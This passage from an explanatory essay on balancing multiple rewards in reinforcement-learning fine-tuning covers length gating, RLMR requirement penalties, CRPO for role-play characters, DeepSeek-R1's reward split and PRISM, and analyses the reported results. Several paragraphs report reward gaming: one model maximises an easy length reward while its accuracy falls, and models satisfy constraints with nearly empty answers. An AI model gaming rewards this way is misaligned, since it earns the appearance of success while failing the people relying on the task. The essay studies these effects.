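Even when two rewards have the same scale, a model can learn the easier one at the expense of the harder one. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models on competition maths, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. In a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the limit's effect. They then tried giving the length point only for correct answers.

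| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy on AIME | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length point for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length point for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length point only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy under both algorithms but also produced more long responses. It also made the effect of changing the weight on length more predictable. Kind phrases, like short answers, are probably easier to learn than competition maths, so a tutor trained on an ungated tone reward might quickly become kind while losing accuracy.

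Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, use an adjustable penalty in place of a gate. They train models for creative writing, where a reward model scores the quality of the prose and a language model checks whether the response obeys every explicit requirement, such as a word limit. A response that breaks any requirement loses δ points. The penalty has to be at least large enough to bring every offender below the group's average:

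δ ≥ (n·r + n·γ − total) / (n − k)

where n is the number of responses, k the number that break a requirement, r the highest score among those k, and γ the smallest permitted gap below the new average. In their example, three responses score 19 in total and the offender scores 8. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, which lowers the offender to 4 and the average to 5.

The guarantee covers only the sign of the advantage, not the ranking. Suppose the quality scores are the tone scores 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the requirement is a correct answer. With γ = 0.25, the smallest penalty is (4 + 1 − 2)/3 = 1, so D's score drops to 0 and ties with the curt correct answers. A larger γ would put D last.

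The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-32B. The first two columns measure writing, as a score out of 10 and a win rate against answers that human experts chose. The other two measure instruction following.

| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval (%) | ComplexBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.14 | 3.93 | 74.78 | 83.36 |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 7.95 | 68.42 | 80.41 |
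| Requirements only | 5.73 | 1.24 | 83.94 | 82.77 |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40 | 73.91 | 84.04 |
| RLMR, without filtering | 7.34 | 9.31 | 77.83 | 87.14 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56 | 79.04 | 86.65 |

Training on requirements alone made the writing worse than before, which agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding that models can learn to obey constraints with nearly empty answers. Training on writing quality alone had the opposite effect, and responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. (The text of the paper gives this model's WritingBench score as 6.35, so the size of its improvement is uncertain.)

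RLMR beat the simple average on all four benchmarks, but the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The full method also discards groups in which all the scores are very high or very low, or every response breaks a requirement. Without this filtering, RLMR's lead on WritingBench fell from 0.80 points to 0.21, but most of its lead on ComplexBench remained. The penalty therefore seems to have helped instruction following more than writing quality.

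According to the abstract, human experts preferred RLMR 72.75% of the time. In the body of the paper, which counts ties separately, RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons with the writing-only model and 33.5% with the averaged reward. The 33.5% win rate suggests a modest advantage over averaging.

### Scoring a character against its own past

GRPO has another weakness in role-playing that none of these formulas removes. It compares each response only with the others sampled for the same prompt. If all four of the tutor's answers sound like a textbook, the correct ones still get positive advantages, and the update reinforces textbook prose along with the arithmetic. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider this one cause of what they call style collapse, in which a character gradually turns into a generic assistant. Their method, character-centric group relative policy optimization (CRPO), changes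 GRPO in three ways.

**Separate streams for task and style.** CRPO normalizes the task reward within the group, because some questions are harder than others. It compares the style reward with a running average for the character:

style advantage = (style score − character's running mean) / character's running standard deviation

The final advantage is λ times the task advantage plus (1 − λ) times the style advantage. The listed balance is 0.55, which presumably puts slightly more weight on the task.

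Suppose all four answers are correct, with style scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the cook's running mean style score is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Normalizing within the group would give the last answer a style advantage of +1.73, although it hardly sounds like a cook. Normalizing against the running mean gives style advantages of −2, −2, −2 and −1. The task advantages are all zero, so after the style advantages are weighted by 0.45, the totals are −0.90, −0.90, −0.90 and −0.45, and training discourages all four answers.

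Tang and colleagues measure style against a running average of the model's own past scores, although they describe it as an absolute standard. A tutor that has never sounded like a cook has a low average, and one that slowly drifts out of character lowers its average as it drifts. The score is also narrow, because the rewards come from Character-R1's checks for the right focus and for wording shared with a reference reply. "Style" here therefore largely means resemblance to a reference.

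For each prompt, CRPO removes the character description, has the model answer as itself, and adds that generic answer to the group as a negative anchor. The anchor should score badly on style, so the update pushes the model away from it. One anchor per group helped, but adding more brought no further benefit.

The paper's account of this step is hard to reconcile with the running average. According to the paper, CRPO compares style scores with the character's past and then also normalizes them within the group. That would cancel the comparison, because subtracting one constant from every score and dividing by another doesn't change the normalized result. The anchor could then make the original problem worse. If three textbook answers had a style score of 0.2 and the anchor had 0.1, each textbook answer would get +0.58 and the anchor would get −1.73.

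**Adjustments for uncertainty.** CRPO shrinks an update when the model assigns about the same probability to the in-character response and the generic one, a sign that it can't distinguish them. It also adjusts the KL penalty for each character, so the policy can move further from the reference model when a character's lines are hard to predict. If the listed suppression setting of 0.02 is the coefficient in the formula, the shrinking would reduce an update by at most 2%, too little to matter much.

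Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 650 examples from CharacterBench. The table shows Qwen's scores on that benchmark, out of 5, and the effect of removing each component.

| Training | Average | Empathy | Human-likeness | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.701 | 2.808 | 3.445 | 3.270 |
| GRPO | 3.829 | 3.097 | 3.405 | 3.295 |
| GDPO | 3.860 | 3.147 | 3.100 | 3.090 |
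| PPO | 3.901 | 3.091 | 3.335 | 3.225 |
| CRPO | 4.043 | 3.354 | 3.300 | 3.130 |
| CRPO without separate streams | 3.811 | 3.228 | 3.010 | 2.915 |
| CRPO without uncertainty adjustments | 3.962 | 3.241 | 3.015 | 3.110 |
| CRPO without anchors | 3.942 | 3.317 | 3.215 | 3.025 |

CRPO had the highest average score of the training methods compared. Memory improved most, from 3.594 to 4.525, and the character's behaviour also matched its description better. But the model sounded less human and was less engaging than before training. The Llama model's average rose from 3.681 to 3.832, while its engagement score fell from 3.320 to 2.785. Character-R1 had similar side effects, so the cause may be the rewards the two methods share.

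The separate streams contributed most. Without them, CRPO did slightly worse than plain GRPO. Tang and colleagues write that removing the anchors hurt engagement most, but their figures show a larger drop without the separate streams.

SocialBench was not used in training, so it better tests whether the skill carries over. With CRPO, Qwen's average rose from 0.769 to 0.802 out of 1, compared with 0.776 for GRPO, and Llama's rose from 0.633 to 0.699, compared with 0.636. Qwen's score for the character's style rose from 0.888 to 0.922, but Llama's fell from 0.725 to 0.704. In a small blind study of 100 conversations, four graduate students also rated CRPO highest. A model won only if it was better on both knowledge and style.

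The comparison with GDPO may be unreliable. One table in the paper wrongly describes GDPO as based on generative flows, so the researchers may not have run the algorithm that Liu and colleagues designed.

### Different rewards for different prompts

DeepSeek-R1's developers largely avoided the problem by not scoring one response for both correctness and general quality. In the last stage of training, Guo and colleagues write the reward as

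reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

but each prompt uses only one of the first two terms. Maths, code and logic prompts get the rule-based reward. General prompts get a reward model's score plus a format reward, and each belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set. Only the language-consistency reward applies to everything.

This arrangement solves the problem of rewards on different scales without a new algorithm. The verifier and the reward model never score answers to the same prompt, so GRPO doesn't need weights to combine their scores. Instead, the balance between the two depends on the mix of prompts and on holding back preference rewards until late in the stage.

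Using a verifier for maths prompts and a reward model for general ones suits a model whose tasks are separate, but it doesn't help much with a tutor, whose prompts belong to both categories. If the developers file the anxious pupil's question under maths, any warmth has to carry over from training on other conversations. If they file it under general prompts, the reward model has to detect that 4/10 is wrong. Splitting the grading may also make conversation worse. In Yin and colleagues' mixed training, conversation scores were lower when a verifier graded the maths half than when the reward model graded everything.

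### Who sets the weights

In most of these projects, the researchers choose the weights themselves. Hu and colleagues' programming reward has seven weights, from 0.05 for correct format to 0.60 for passing every test. Equal weights, like those in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward, are also a choice. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be wrong when one goal has priority, as safety might have over style, or when one reward model is less reliable than another. The same objection applies to fixed rubric weights.

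An algorithm can also adjust the reward weights during training. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains role-playing models on separate scores for basic dialogue, knowledge of the persona and style. The researchers note that long answers with bullet points tend to score well on knowledge but break character. At each step, MOA gives the most weight to the score that is rising fastest compared with its recent trend, on the grounds that it is currently the easiest to learn. It also ignores responses that do well overall but badly on that score. Favouring the easiest score may speed up learning, but Liu and colleagues introduced their gate to stop an easy reward from taking over.

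Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, postpone the choice until the model is in use. Their method, PRISM, trains one language model with a separate learned prefix for each reward, plus one for responses that fail on any of them. When the model answers, it computes the scores for the next token under every prefix and combines them:

combined score = Σ weight × score under that reward's prefix − γ × score under the failure prefix

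A tutoring service that could identify which pupils were anxious and which were in a hurry could therefore raise the weight on tone for the anxious pupils and lower it for the hurried ones, without retraining the model.

Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on science questions, tool use, helpfulness and safety. On the science questions, with rewards for accuracy and format, they report that PRISM beat the best alternative by 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points for three models. The 8.0 appears to contain an arithmetic error. Averaging PRISM's scores in the same way as the other methods' reduces it to about 2.6. Much of the 17.8-point lead came from following the format, which the other methods had done poorly.

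None of these techniques determines what the weights should be. Each weight rests on an assumption about what serves people, which developers can test with them. Giving tone and accuracy one point each assumes that B, the curt correct answer, serves the pupil as well as D, the kind wrong one. Teachers could compare such pairs directly, and few would probably agree that the two are equally good. Harder pairs would be more informative, such as a kind answer with a small mistake and a cold one that is perfect. The developers could then train tutors with several different weights and have pupils compare them, because Liu and colleagues' length experiment shows that a model may barely respond to a change in a weight until the change is large.
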